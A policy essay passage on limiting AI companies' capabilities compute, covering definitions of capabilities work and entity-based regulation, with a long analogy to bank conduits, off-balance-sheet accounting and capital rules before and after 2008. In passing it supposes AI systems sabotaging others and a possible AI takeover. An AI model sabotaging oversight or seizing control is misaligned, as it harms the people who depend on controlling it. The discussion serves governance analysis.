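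The reports would first appear in the safety framework that large developers must publish under SB 53. Dean and Larsen want the reports moved as soon as possible to documents where a false statement carries real liability, such as a company's financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards to check the figures more carefully if signing them could amount to lying.

These accounts would expose much more than a compute total. An auditor of Dean and Larsen's log might have to read staff code, research plans and customers' conversations. Competitors would also get a regular measure of how much a company spends on research, with descriptions of some of its projects. A company could protect most of its secrets by giving those descriptions only to the auditor and publishing the percentages. But then outsiders would have to take the auditor's word for the classification, which is the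 part of the report most open to dispute.

### Which work counts as capabilities work

Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a fuller definition in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want restrictions on the activities the definition covers to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabel or adjust their work to get around the restrictions. They also want experts to mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even where they disagree about how useful it is.

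Classifying everything an AI company does as capabilities work would satisfy all of this. Westover and Sheffield exclude some work anyway, so that companies can use the remaining compute to improve safety and people outside the companies keep access to the models. They think outside access spreads both power and information about what models can do. The exclusions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". They suggest that a regulator could drop either exclusion if it proved too hard to judge, and count that work as capabilities work too.

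The proposed definition is meant to be approximate, because the boundaries of the work that makes models more capable are too fuzzy to draw exactly. It is meant to err toward counting harmless work rather than missing work that speeds up progress. The proposal treats the classification of activities that use very little compute as unimportant. That is reasonable for a limit on compute, since these activities barely change the total, but some of them, such as distillation, can still matter a great deal.

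A company might train a model to find errors in computer code, then use it to catch sabotage by other AI systems or to score attempts when training its next coding model. The chips do the same work in both cases. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, the project counts as capabilities work if it contributes to capabilities at all, and Westover and Sheffield's preference for over-inclusion would also favour counting it. A company under a limit would then have less reason to do safety research with commercial uses, which may include some of the most valuable safety research. The exemption that Casper and colleagues favour wouldn't cover the project, because it applies only to work that does nothing but reduce risks.

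The EU can avoid disputes over what counts as safety training by counting it along with everything else. A company-wide account meant to shift compute into safety research would have to distinguish that research from other work. Regulators would have fewer arguments about which model an operation belongs to, but more about what the operation was for. Logs can show which model a chip was running, but regulators would often have to ask the people who ordered the work about its purpose.

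### A limit on the share, and other uses of the accounts

On the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting capabilities work to a share of each company's compute. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI. They think the delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover and should be used to put a more durable policy in place. They say they aren't very confident in any single detail of the plan.

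Limiting the share of compute a company uses for capabilities work doesn't limit the total amount. A company that cut its share from 66 percent to 15 percent would do less than a quarter of its previous capabilities work, but it would return to the old amount once it had 4.4 times as many chips. A regulator that wanted a lasting limit would have to lower the percentage as companies grew, or set an absolute figure.

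Other plans would need less classification. The simplest option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, which a regulator could enforce by requiring companies to use all their compute to run models. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) discuss a rule that would let companies use only models several months old for AI research. The regulator wouldn't need a compute total to enforce this rule, but would have to know which model did which work. Elifland and romeo consider a compute limit about as good as such a delay, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would move resources only after automated AI research had passed a threshold for severe risk.

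The accounts also need more than two categories, because a report with a single figure for capabilities work wouldn't show whether customers had given up any compute. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take compute for safety research either from its customers or from capabilities research. In one version, where development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, taking the compute from customers early on reduces the chance to 51 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research lowered it by at most one more percentage point. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts.

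None of these plans is close to becoming law. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody yet knows what pacing means or how to implement it, and warns that policymakers may adopt a flawed version unless someone works this out.

### Regulating developers by their size

A company-wide measure can also determine which companies have duties, without limiting what those companies do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying a law to a developer once its yearly spending on AI research and development, or on compute, passes a set amount. American law already regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

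Ball and Ramakrishnan argue, in part, that questions about counting will keep multiplying. Training runs often fail and restart from a checkpoint, so a rule has to specify whether the repeated work counts twice. A rule may also have to address a model above the threshold that discovers a better design for AI models, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. The question is whether the new model should be covered because of where its design came from. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think such questions are unanswerable, but they expect states to answer them differently, so that one state would cover a model that another leaves out. A spending test covers the developer regardless of how these questions are answered.

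They also point to OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. SB 1047 almost certainly wouldn't have covered the model, but a test based on company spending would have covered OpenAI. Some duties, such as protecting secret algorithms or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems, don't concern any particular model.

One of their hard cases, a model that learns continuously from use, is just as hard for Dean and Larsen. Running such a model for customers also trains it. In the table's second example, all the compute that serves customers would then count as capabilities work, raising the total from 20 to 71 percent. A spending test would avoid the problem if it covered all compute, but not if it covered only research.

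Existing laws use company size, but only as an extra condition. California and New York reserve their heavier duties for developers that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A developer must first have a model above 10^26 operations, so the disputes over counting remain. The FRONTIER Act's spending test is closer to what Ball and Ramakrishnan want, but it has the same limitation.

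Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, but a company can develop a dangerous model long before it earns much revenue, and a revenue test alone would also cover unrelated businesses such as supermarket chains. Spending on AI development is a better test because developers have to spend the money before they have the model. A spending test would still need rules on what to include, such as the wages of engineers who work on both research and products. Errors in that figure would matter less than errors in a model's compute total, since a company that spends several billion dollars a year is far above any likely threshold.

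Small developers with capable models are a more serious problem. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, and spending falls in proportion, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $28 million in two years. A company could also start from an open model and pay only for further training. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach suits a field in which, by their count, five to ten American firms build the most advanced systems. It would work less well if that number grew. They don't reject model-based rules altogether. A test of a model's abilities would be a sensible backstop for companies below the spending threshold.

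A company test must also define which entities count as part of the company. Counting affiliates stops a developer from splitting its revenue between subsidiaries. But affiliates are only companies under common control, so a developer could commission training from a company that it pays but doesn't control, much as banks used conduits before 2008.

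## Bank conduits before 2008: how assets stayed off the balance sheet

A bank could use a conduit to finance its customers' loans and carry most of the risk without reporting the loans as its own assets. The bank was called the conduit's sponsor. The conduit had only a token amount of equity. It raised money by selling commercial paper, which is debt repaid within weeks or months, and bought mortgages, unpaid invoices, credit card debt and securities backed by loans. According to *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* (2007), a paper for accountants, companies selling invoices received a little less than face value, so the first small losses fell on them.

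*Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) reports that most conduits held assets lasting three to five years and financed them with paper lasting 30 days or less. A conduit that bought $100 billion of four-year loans therefore had to sell new paper every month to repay the old. The buyers were mainly money market funds, which want safe investments. They bought the paper because the bank promised to lend the conduit money, or buy its assets at face value, if it couldn't sell new paper. If investors stopped buying when the loans were worth $95 billion, the bank would have to pay $100 billion and lose $5 billion.

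This promise was usually a "liquidity guarantee". Unlike a full credit guarantee, it didn't oblige the bank to pay for assets already in default. But contracts defined default by measures that change slowly, such as a rating below investment grade or the share of borrowers behind on payments. The paper almost always came due before the assets met that definition, so the bank had to pay.

Asset-backed commercial paper outstanding in the US doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. At that point it was the country's largest money market instrument, ahead of Treasury bills at about $940 billion.

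### Votes, qualifying entities and the 3 percent practice

Traditionally, a company consolidated an entity if it held a majority of the voting shares, and if nobody had a majority, nobody consolidated it, as a Deloitte accountant explains in Project Finance's *New Rules For Off-Balance-Sheet Financing*. This test works for an ordinary company, whose shareholders choose the directors who run it. But a conduit's founding documents largely determined what it could buy and how it could borrow, so votes decided little. An outsider could own all the shares for a small sum while the bank managed the conduit and guaranteed its debts.

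US rules also exempted "qualifying special-purpose entities", which held passive financial assets, such as a fixed pool of mortgages, and followed instructions written in advance. A company that sold assets to one didn't have to consolidate it. The exemption suited mortgage pools better than conduits that kept buying new assets from many sellers. It survived the reforms of 2003, but the standard FAS 166 abolished it in 2009. IAS Plus, an accounting news service, describes the proposal to abolish it.

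For other special-purpose entities, the old rules could free the sponsor from consolidating if an independent investor had money at risk, according to IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules* (2003). In practice, accountants accepted an outside stake of 3 percent of the entity's assets. An entity with $100 billion of assets would have needed $3 billion from outsiders, and the sponsor could have been liable for the other $97 billion.

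The energy company Enron made this practice notorious. In November 2001, shortly before its bankruptcy, Enron admitted that an entity called Chewco had failed the 3 percent test because part of the supposedly independent investment was backed by cash from a partnership connected with Enron. Enron had to add Chewco's debts to its accounts for several earlier years. Enron had broken the rule, but a company with a genuine 3 percent investor could legally have kept just as much debt off its balance sheet.

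### FIN 46: whoever bears most of the expected losses

In January 2003, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards, issued an interpretation, FIN 46, and revised it that December. FIN 46 applied to "variable interest entities", which are roughly entities that have too little equity to support themselves or whose shareholders lack real control. Conduits generally qualified on both grounds.

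FIN 46 required the "primary beneficiary" to consolidate such an entity. This was the party that would absorb most of its expected losses or receive most of its expected returns. If different parties had most of the losses and most of the returns, the one with the losses consolidated the entity, as the Journal of Accountancy explains. If no party had a majority of either, no one had to consolidate it.

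The new test seemed to require banks to put their conduits on the balance sheet, since the banks both guaranteed the conduits and collected the fees. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, put conduit assets at about $55 billion for Citigroup, $39.5 billion for Bank One and $20 billion for JP Morgan Chase. Adding these assets to the balance sheet would have lowered the banks' returns on assets and interest margins.

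However, "expected losses" in FIN 46 are much smaller than the losses a conduit could suffer. The sponsor imagines many possible outcomes and assigns a probability to each. It then calculates the average outcome and adds up the shortfalls below it:

expected losses = Σ probability × shortfall below the average outcome

A huge loss with a tiny probability therefore adds little to the total. Banks could sell an outsider an "expected-loss note", which absorbed the likely small losses, while keeping the unlikely large ones themselves.

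The table shows an invented example of a conduit with $100 billion of assets. An outside investor buys a note for $100 million and takes the first $100 million of losses, and the bank takes any further losses.

| Loss on the assets | Probability | Investor loses | Bank loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | Nothing | Nothing |
| $100 million | 49.9% | $100 million | Nothing |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | $100 million | $9.9 billion |
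| Average | | $50 million | $9.9 million |

On average, the investor bears 83 percent of the losses. FIN 46 measures losses from the average outcome instead of from zero, which changes the figures, but the investor still bears the majority. The investor is therefore the primary beneficiary, and the bank doesn't consolidate the conduit, although in the worst case the bank would lose 99 times as much as the investor.

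The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the probability of the $10 billion loss is 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent, and the probability of the $100 million loss is 49 percent, the bank's expected loss rises to $99 million. The bank then bears most of the expected losses and has to consolidate the whole $100 billion.

### Selling the notes

Jonathan Widich, who managed a conduit with $1.2 billion of assets at Mellon Financial, told CFO how his team estimated its expected losses. The conduit had never come close to a loss in 12 years, but the accountants wouldn't accept an estimate of zero. The team treated every downgraded asset as if it had defaulted, added historical losses from corporate defaults, and simulated thousands of combinations. The estimate came to single-digit basis points (hundredths of a percent). Even 9 basis points would have been only about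 $1.1 million for the whole conduit.

GlobalCapital's *Expected Loss Notes Could Solve CDO Consolidation Puzzle* lists hedge funds among the intended buyers. The buyer was supposed to consolidate the conduit. In the invented example, an investor with $100 million at stake would report $100 billion of assets that it hadn't financed. Its balance sheet would be no more accurate than the bank's, which leaves those assets out.

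Buyers wanted high returns, but the notes were so small that they cost the banks little. A yield of 20 to 25 percent on the invented note would cost $20 million to $25 million a year, or 2 to 2.5 basis points of the conduit's assets. Banks also considered two alternatives. The companies that had sold assets to the conduit could take them back onto their own books, but few wanted to. Three or more sponsors could merge their conduits so that none bore a majority of the losses, but each would then be exposed to losses from its competitors' customers.

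Most large US sponsors chose the notes. Citigroup restructured two large conduits in 2003, which left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet, according to Acharya and colleagues. Bank of America used a note to take $8 billion off its balance sheet in October 2003. In 2004, it administered $45.4 billion in unconsolidated conduits and $7.7 billion in consolidated ones.

The notes faced an early test when the Italian food company Parmalat turned out to be a fraud. Citibank's conduit Eureka held $200 million of invoices connected with the company, and the bank bought them from the conduit as soon as their quality was in doubt. Asset Securitization Report's *Market leader Citigroup to set expected loss precedent* describes the uncertainty over whether the note's buyer would bear any loss. Contracts apparently left investors exposed to assets that a sponsor had removed, for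 a period that varied from deal to deal. Ronald Lott, who wrote FIN 46 at FASB, worried that banks' calculations might leave out losses on assets they bought before an official default. He thought that if the bank took losses ahead of the investor, the conduit might belong on its balance sheet.

Bens and Monahan (2008) studied how sponsors reacted to FIN 46 and a similar Canadian rule in *Altering Investment Decisions to Manage Financial Reporting Outcomes*. According to a summary by the business school INSEAD, the volume of conduit paper began to fall when FASB first proposed FIN 46, mainly because North American banks sponsored less of it. Those banks also paid for costly restructurings to avoid consolidation. Acharya and colleagues write that Bens and Monahan identified 13 banks that reported restructuring, including nearly every large US sponsor.

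This is good evidence that the accounting rule mattered to banks, since consolidation by itself doesn't change what anyone owes. The decline among North American banks in particular also counts against a worldwide fall in demand as the main explanation. But the decline doesn't show that the rule reduced risk, because a bank that restructured its conduit kept nearly all of its exposure to a severe loss.

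### Capital requirements: a separate count

Accounting rules determine which assets a bank reports, while capital rules determine how much of its funding must come from shareholders and similar sources that can absorb losses. Regulators often start from the accounts when applying capital rules, but they can add or exclude assets.

In 1988 the Basel Committee of bank supervisors agreed the first international capital rules, which required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. Most private loans had a weight of 100 percent, so $100 of loans required $8 of capital. For a promise to lend or to guarantee debts, the bank first multiplied the amount promised by a conversion factor. The factor was 100 percent for a guarantee of someone's debts and 50 percent for a commitment to lend that lasted more than a year. It was zero for commitments of up to a year,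 because the committee considered their risk too small to matter.

A bank could keep a conduit's credit line within the one-year limit and still support much longer-lasting assets by repeatedly renewing the line. In a joint rule, *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (OCC, 2004), US regulators acknowledged that such a line exposed the bank to credit risk whatever its length. They had proposed a conversion factor of 20 percent. Seven of the organisations that commented called this too high, citing low past losses, and six of them suggested 5 to 10 percent. The regulators settled on 10 percent.

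The table applies these rules to $100 billion of assets with a weight of 100 percent.

| The bank's connection to the assets | Amount counted | Capital at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| Holds them on its own books | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| Guarantees the conduit's debts in full | $100 billion | $8 billion |
| Credit line of more than a year | $50 billion | $4 billion |
| Credit line of up to a year, original Basel rules | Nothing | Nothing |
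| Credit line of up to a year, US rule of 2004 | $10 billion | $0.8 billion |

These amounts depend on the type of asset. US rules gave securities with the top rating, AAA, a risk weight of 20 percent. A bank would need $1.6 billion in capital to hold $100 billion of them on its books, but only $0.16 billion for a short-term credit line under the 2004 rule. The saving is still 90 percent, but it is much smaller in dollars.

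Sponsors often gave a conduit a limited credit guarantee as well as the credit line. In the regulators' example, a bank guarantees the first 10 percent of losses and provides credit lines for all the assets. The bank counts 10 percent of the assets in full because of the guarantee, plus a tenth of the other 90 percent. For assets with a weight of 100 percent, the capital requirement is $1.52 billion, less than a fifth of what it would be if the assets were on the bank's books.

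A credit line qualified for the 10 percent factor only if it met a test of asset quality. The bank could not use the line to buy assets 90 or more days overdue, or rated assets that had fallen below investment grade. This prevented banks from calling an open guarantee against bad loans a credit line. It did little about the main weakness, which was that the conduit's paper matured within weeks, so the bank could have to buy assets that had fallen sharply in value but still passed the test.

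The 2004 rule also let a bank that had to consolidate a conduit under FIN 46 leave the conduit's assets out of its risk-weighted total and hold capital against its guarantees and credit lines instead. The regulators argued that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure". They didn't extend this relief to the leverage ratio, a simpler measure of core capital against total assets on the balance sheet. If a bank had $60 billion of core capital and $1 trillion of assets, consolidating a $100 billion conduit would lower its leverage ratio from 6 percent to about 5.5 percent. An expected-loss note was still useful because it kept the conduit's assets out of the leverage ratio too.

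European banks began to adopt international accounting standards that generally put conduits on their balance sheets. But most national regulators left the assets out of the capital calculation, so European banks kept sponsoring conduits. Spain and Portugal required as much capital for conduit assets as for a bank's own, and Acharya and colleagues found that no Spanish or Portuguese bank sponsored a conduit. Two countries are a small sample, but this suggests that capital requirements mattered more to banks than accounting treatment.

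The economic evidence supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. Acharya and colleagues estimate that capital of 8 percent would have cost a bank 40 basis points of the assets a year, assuming shareholders want an extra return of 5 percent. They put revenue from conduits at about 10 basis points, so full capital would have turned a small profit into a loss of 30. With a tenth of the capital, as under the 2004 rule, the cost falls to 4 basis points and the conduit is profitable. However, the revenue figure comes from only two banks, and CFO reported that companies paid 25 to 200 basis points to use a conduit. Some of that presumably covered other costs, but at the upper end a conduit might have been worthwhile even with full capital.

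### Who bore the losses

Acharya and colleagues tested whether banks used conduits to avoid capital requirements and whether the risk left the banks. They collected reports by the rating agency Moody's on 938 conduits from 2001 to 2009, and records of 777,758 US commercial paper sales from January 2007 to February 2008. They combined the conduit data with the accounts of 126 American and European banks, each with more than $50 billion in assets.

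At the start of 2007, 301 conduits had $1.24 trillion of commercial paper outstanding. Commercial banks sponsored 74 percent of it, and liquidity guarantees covered 61 percent. Citigroup, the largest sponsor, had $90.9 billion of core capital, and its conduits had $92.7 billion of paper outstanding. The conduits of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had paper outstanding worth more than twice the bank's core capital.

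Banks with less equity relative to their total assets sponsored more paper with liquidity guarantees. A bank whose equity ratio was one standard deviation higher had about 10 percentage points less exposure as a share of its equity, against an average of 25 percent. Acharya and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship for credit guarantees, which did not reduce the capital requirement. They take this difference as evidence that capital savings drove the use of liquidity guarantees. That evidence is limited, because average exposure through credit guarantees was only 1.8 percent of equity and the estimates for them are too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. The timing supports their explanation better. Liquidity-guaranteed paper sponsored by commercial banks grew from $500 billion in September 2004, just as the new capital rule took effect, to $900 billion in July 2007,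 although the mortgage boom of those years also gave conduits more to buy.

The guarantees were tested on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on overnight conduit paper rose from 10 to 150 basis points above the Federal Reserve's main rate. Many investors refused to buy new paper, and the amount outstanding fell to $833 billion by December.

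How a conduit fared depended heavily on its guarantee. In the following months, the amount of paper with weaker guarantees fell by about half relative to paper with liquidity guarantees. Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between liquidity and credit guarantees, so investors seem to have considered them equally safe. The researchers then used Moody's announcements to check which conduits repaid their investors, and counted a closed conduit as in default if they found no statement that it had repaid them.

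| Guarantee | Paper in July 2007 | Share in default by December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit: the bank pays whatever the assets are worth | $204 billion | 0% |
| Liquidity: the bank pays unless the assets are in default | $844 billion | 0% |
| Extendible notes: the conduit can delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | $243 billion | 7.4% |
| Structured investment vehicle: longer-term debt has no guarantee | $104 billion | 16.6% |

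Of the conduits' commercial paper, 97.5 percent was repaid or still being repaid on time. No public figures exist for losses on the conduits' assets, so Acharya and colleagues assumed rates of 5 and 15 percent. At 5 percent, sponsors would have lost $68 billion and outside investors $1.7 billion. At 15 percent, the losses would have been $204 billion and $5.2 billion. These amounts are guesses, but the split between sponsors and investors doesn't depend on the assumed rate, because the calculation applies the same rate to both. The calculation somewhat overstates the sponsors' share because it ignores small losses to note buyers or to the companies that had sold the assets.

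Separate evidence from share prices suggests that shareholders expected losses on the conduits to reach the banks. From 8 to 10 August, a bank whose conduit paper equalled its equity lost about 1.1 percentage points more of its market value than a bank with no conduit paper, after allowing for differences such as size and country. The same comparison shows no significant effect in any month from January to July.

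Conduit exposure ruined some smaller banks. Sachsen Landesbank, a German public bank, had $12.5 billion of conduit paper and $1.3 billion of core capital, so a loss of about 10 percent would have wiped out almost all of that capital. It couldn't honour its guarantees and needed a rescue on 17 August 2007. Acharya and colleagues calculate that an 8 percent capital requirement would have come to $69 billion for the 30 largest bank sponsors, though a lower risk weight for AAA securities would reduce that figure. They acknowledge that the requirement wouldn't have covered every possible loss, but think it would probably have discouraged banks from setting up conduits at all.

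### Reassessing the odds, and Citigroup's rescue

The crisis also undermined the calculations behind the expected-loss notes. FIN 46 required a sponsor to reconsider who the primary beneficiary was after certain events, such as a conduit's purchase of new assets. In October 2007, *Consolidation of Commercial Paper Conduits* advised sponsors that they couldn't dismiss the summer's events as an anomaly. If market prices implied a greater risk of default than the bank's own model, the bank had to use the market's assumptions. As in the invented example, a higher probability of a large loss could make the bank the primary beneficiary again, even if no contract had changed.

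A bank could also take on losses it had no legal duty to bear. Citigroup managed seven structured investment vehicles, which resembled conduits but borrowed mostly through longer-term notes without a bank guarantee. Accountancy Age's *Citi brings $49bn SIVs on balance sheet* reports that Citigroup had insisted it wouldn't consolidate them. By December 2007, investors were reluctant to lend to the vehicles and two rating agencies were considering downgrades. The New York Sun's *Citigroup To Bail Out Its Seven SIVs* reports that HSBC and the German bank WestLB had already rescued theirs.

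Citigroup's *Citi Commits Support Facility for Citi-Advised SIVs* (2007) announced on 13 December that the bank would provide a credit facility to ensure that the vehicles could repay their senior debt. Because of this commitment, Citigroup had to consolidate them. The vehicles had already reduced their assets, excluding cash, from $87 billion in August to $49 billion. Including the vehicles' cash, Citigroup added $62 billion of assets and the same amount of liabilities to its balance sheet.

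Citigroup estimated that consolidating the vehicles would lower its main risk-based capital ratio by about 0.16 percentage points. The relief in the 2004 capital rule covered only programmes that issued mostly commercial paper. The vehicles had $10 billion of commercial paper and $48 billion of longer-term notes outstanding, so their assets would have counted in full toward the ratio once Citigroup consolidated them.

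Outside investors in the vehicles' junior notes would still take the first losses, and those notes had a market value of $2.5 billion, about 4 percent of the assets. In 2003, accountants had let banks remove whole conduits from their balance sheets by selling notes that covered losses of around 0.1 percent of assets. By December 2007, notes covering about 40 times that share weren't enough to keep the vehicles off Citigroup's balance sheet once it had promised to support them, probably because large losses had come to seem more likely.

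## Consolidation and capital rules after 2008

In June 2009, eighteen months after Citigroup took its vehicles back, FASB issued two standards, both in force from the start of 2010. Investors, bank regulators and others had complained that banks' accounts didn't show the risks the banks kept in unconsolidated entities. FAS 166 ended the exemption for qualifying special-purpose entities, so passive mortgage pools came under the ordinary consolidation test. FAS 167 based that test on control instead of the expected-loss calculation.

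### Power and a significant stake

To be an entity's primary beneficiary under FAS 167, a company must have power over the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance. It must also bear losses, or have a right to gains, that could be significant to the entity. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) added FAS 167 to the permanent code of US accounting rules.

Under this test, the bank in the previous section's invented example would have to consolidate its conduit because it made the decisions and could lose $9.9 billion. This would be true whether the probability of that loss was 0.1 percent or 1 percent. A law firm writing on Mondaq (2009) therefore expected sponsors to consolidate more conduits.

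| Arrangement | Before 2010 | Since 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| A bank runs a conduit and sells a note that takes the small losses | The note's buyer consolidates | The bank consolidates |
| A bank sells mortgages to a fixed pool, keeps the riskiest securities and manages the bad loans | Usually nobody consolidates | The bank consolidates |
| The same pool, but an unrelated company manages the bad loans | Usually nobody consolidates | The bank probably doesn't consolidate |

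Deloitte's *Back on-balance sheet* (2010) explains that companies also have to repeat the assessment continually, whereas FIN 46 required a new one only after certain events.

The International Accounting Standards Board, whose standards most countries outside the United States use, adopted a similar test in IFRS 10, which it issued in 2011 and companies began to apply in 2013. An investor controls an entity if it has power over the relevant activities, is exposed to variable returns, and can use its power to affect those returns. The third condition separates a company that acts for itself from a manager who acts for others.

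FASB had trouble with that distinction. A fund manager chooses a fund's investments and may earn a large share of the gains in fees, so FAS 167 would have made many managers report their clients' money as their own assets. According to PwC (2014), most people who prepared or used accounts thought this would not be useful to readers. FASB let many funds keep the old test of risks and rewards.

### What came back onto the books in 2010

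*The Real Effects of FAS 166/167 on Banks’ Mortgage Approval and Sale* (Dou, Ryan and Xie, 2018) estimates that 50 US banks consolidated entities with $811 billion of assets, or 5.6 percent of all bank assets. Conduits held about 10 percent of this, and other securitisation entities, mostly trusts that held credit card debt, held around 80 percent.

Citigroup alone consolidated about $137 billion of assets and $146 billion of liabilities on 1 January 2010, mostly related to credit cards, according to the transcript of its results call, *花旗銀行 (C) 2010 Q1 法說會逐字稿* (2010). Because the liabilities exceeded the assets, this reduced its equity by roughly $9 billion. JPMorgan consolidated its card trusts, its conduits and some mortgage entities. According to Asset Securitization Report, this reduced its equity by about $4 billion and its Tier 1 ratio, which compares core capital with risk-weighted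 assets, by about 0.3 percentage points. The main cause was a reserve of around $7 billion before tax for losses on the card debt.

Capital requirements rose because bank regulators chose this time to follow the accounting treatment. In 2004 they had let banks leave a consolidated conduit's assets out of the risk-weighted total. In December 2009 they ended that relief and counted the assets of every consolidated entity in both the risk-based ratios and the leverage ratio. For a conduit with $100 billion of ordinary loans and a short-term credit line from the bank, required capital rose from $0.8 billion to $8 billion. To ease the transition, regulators let banks exclude the newly consolidated assets from their risk-based ratios for the first half of 2010 and count only half of them in the second, National Mortgage News reported.

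Dou and colleagues estimate that the new standards lowered the Tier 1 ratio of the affected banks by about one percentage point on average.

### Counting a promise without consolidating the entity

Under consolidation rules, a bank puts either all of an entity's assets on its balance sheet or none of them. Since 2008, regulators have added rules that count part of an unconsolidated entity's risk.

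The Basel III leverage ratio requires core capital of at least 3 percent of a bank's total exposure, which includes promises as well as assets. Under the old US leverage ratio, a bank could guarantee an unconsolidated conduit's debts without affecting the ratio. The table applies the main conversion factors from the Basel Committee's 2017 version to a promise of $100 billion.

| Promise | Conversion factor | Exposure | Capital at 3% |
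|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of another party's debts | 100% | $100 billion | $3 billion |
| Ordinary credit line of any length | 40% | $40 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Credit line the bank can cancel at any time without conditions | 10% | $10 billion | $0.3 billion |

National rules can differ from these figures. The single factor for ordinary credit lines removes the old incentive to offer 364-day lines and keep renewing them. The lowest factor leaves a smaller, similar incentive, because a bank may have a legal right to cancel a line but never dare to use that right.

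A conversion factor applies only where a bank has made a commitment, and Citigroup had made none to the holders of its vehicles' longer-term notes. In October 2017 the Basel Committee therefore issued guidelines on "step-in risk". Its announcement, *Final guidelines on identification and management of step-in risk* (2017), defines this as the risk that a bank will support a troubled entity beyond its contractual obligations, or without having any.

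Each bank lists the unconsolidated entities that it sponsors, invests in or is otherwise involved with. It can drop those too small to matter and those that a law, not just a contract, forbids it to support. The bank then checks the rest against eleven indicators in the Basel Committee's current text, *Step-in risk* (2026). Several of them, such as long-term assets financed with short-term debt, describe Citigroup's vehicles. Others concern what investors believe. Investors may be counting on the bank for a rescue if they accept a lower return than the entity's assets would justify, or if the entity carries the bank's name.

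A bank that finds a significant risk estimates what a rescue would cost, chooses a response and reports to its supervisor, who can challenge both. One possible response adapts the conversion factor to a promise that nobody has made:

amount counted = conversion factor × (the entity's assets and commitments − exposures that already require capital)

If an entity has $50 billion of assets and the bank already holds capital against a $10 billion exposure to it, $40 billion remains. With a factor of 50 percent, the bank would count another $20 billion, which requires $1.6 billion of capital at 8 percent. Where an entity seems designed to avoid consolidation, or banks have rescued similar entities before, the guidelines create a strong presumption that it belongs in the bank's regulatory total, whatever the accounts show. Similarly, the European Commission has the power to designate an AI model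 that is below the compute threshold.

None of this happens automatically, which is a weakness. The guidelines add no fixed capital charge, and the bank that would have to hold the capital makes the first assessment and picks the factor. Supervisors can impose a punitive charge after a rescue, but the bank would face it just after spending money on the rescue. Publishing the assessments could also lead investors to read an admitted risk of stepping in as a promise to do so. BIS's *Step-in risk* (2021) says the Committee had expected countries to apply the guidelines by 2020.

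### How banks responded to FAS 166 and 167

Dou and colleagues tested whether the new accounting changed what banks did, using a sample of 4.7 million mortgage applications to 973 banks from 2005 to 2014. Thirty-three of the banks had consolidated at least one entity, and together they held more than half of the industry's assets. Data on applications make it possible to separate a bank's willingness to lend from its customers' wish to borrow.

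After a bank consolidated entities equal to 10 percent of its other assets, it approved 3.8 percent fewer of its mortgage applications and sold 11.1 percent more of the mortgages it made. Together these changes reduced the mortgages on its balance sheet by about 3.15 percent of total assets. The additional sales accounted for 2.6 points of that and the additional refusals for the rest.

The financial crisis is the obvious alternative explanation, because it hurt large banks that securitised loans more than it hurt other banks. To test this, Dou and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the same banks had consolidated their entities in 2008, and found no significant effect. They also compared banks that had to consolidate with banks whose securitisation entities stayed off the books, and found a similar gap. The responses were stronger where the capital ratio had fallen further and for riskier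 mortgages, which is consistent with an effect of capital requirements. The direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size, because other rules for large banks also changed after 2010 and 33 banks is a small number. The results also provide little evidence about conduits, because the sample leaves out banks in the years when they had one on their books.

Most of the sold mortgages probably went to institutions with lower capital requirements or none. Unlike in 2007, the risk left the banks, but it stayed in the financial system. Dou and colleagues warn that this may have made the overall system less stable.

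Biswas, Koufopoulos and Li also find in *Bank response to higher capital requirements under anticipated adverse selection* that affected banks reduced their risk-weighted assets, and that the average effect came from banks whose assets are hard for outsiders to judge. Tian and Zhang, as summarised by Dou and colleagues, found that eight credit card banks cut their card lending but improved its quality.

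Some banks changed the terms of their securitizations rather than their lending. The most important decision in a mortgage pool is usually how to handle borrowers who stop paying, and the loan servicer makes that decision. *Have SFAS 166 and SFAS 167 improved the financial reporting for securitizations?* finds that banks, particularly those short of capital, gave up servicing powers to third parties and so got the accounting treatment they wanted. The study treats this as legitimate and in line with the intent of the standards. A bank that does this gives up real control over bad loans, but it can still keep the riskiest securities and bear most of the losses.

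### Meta's Hyperion data centre

In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana. The funds own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. The campus will cost about $27 billion. Beignet Investor, a holding company for the Blue Owl share, raised most of the money by selling $27.3 billion of bonds.

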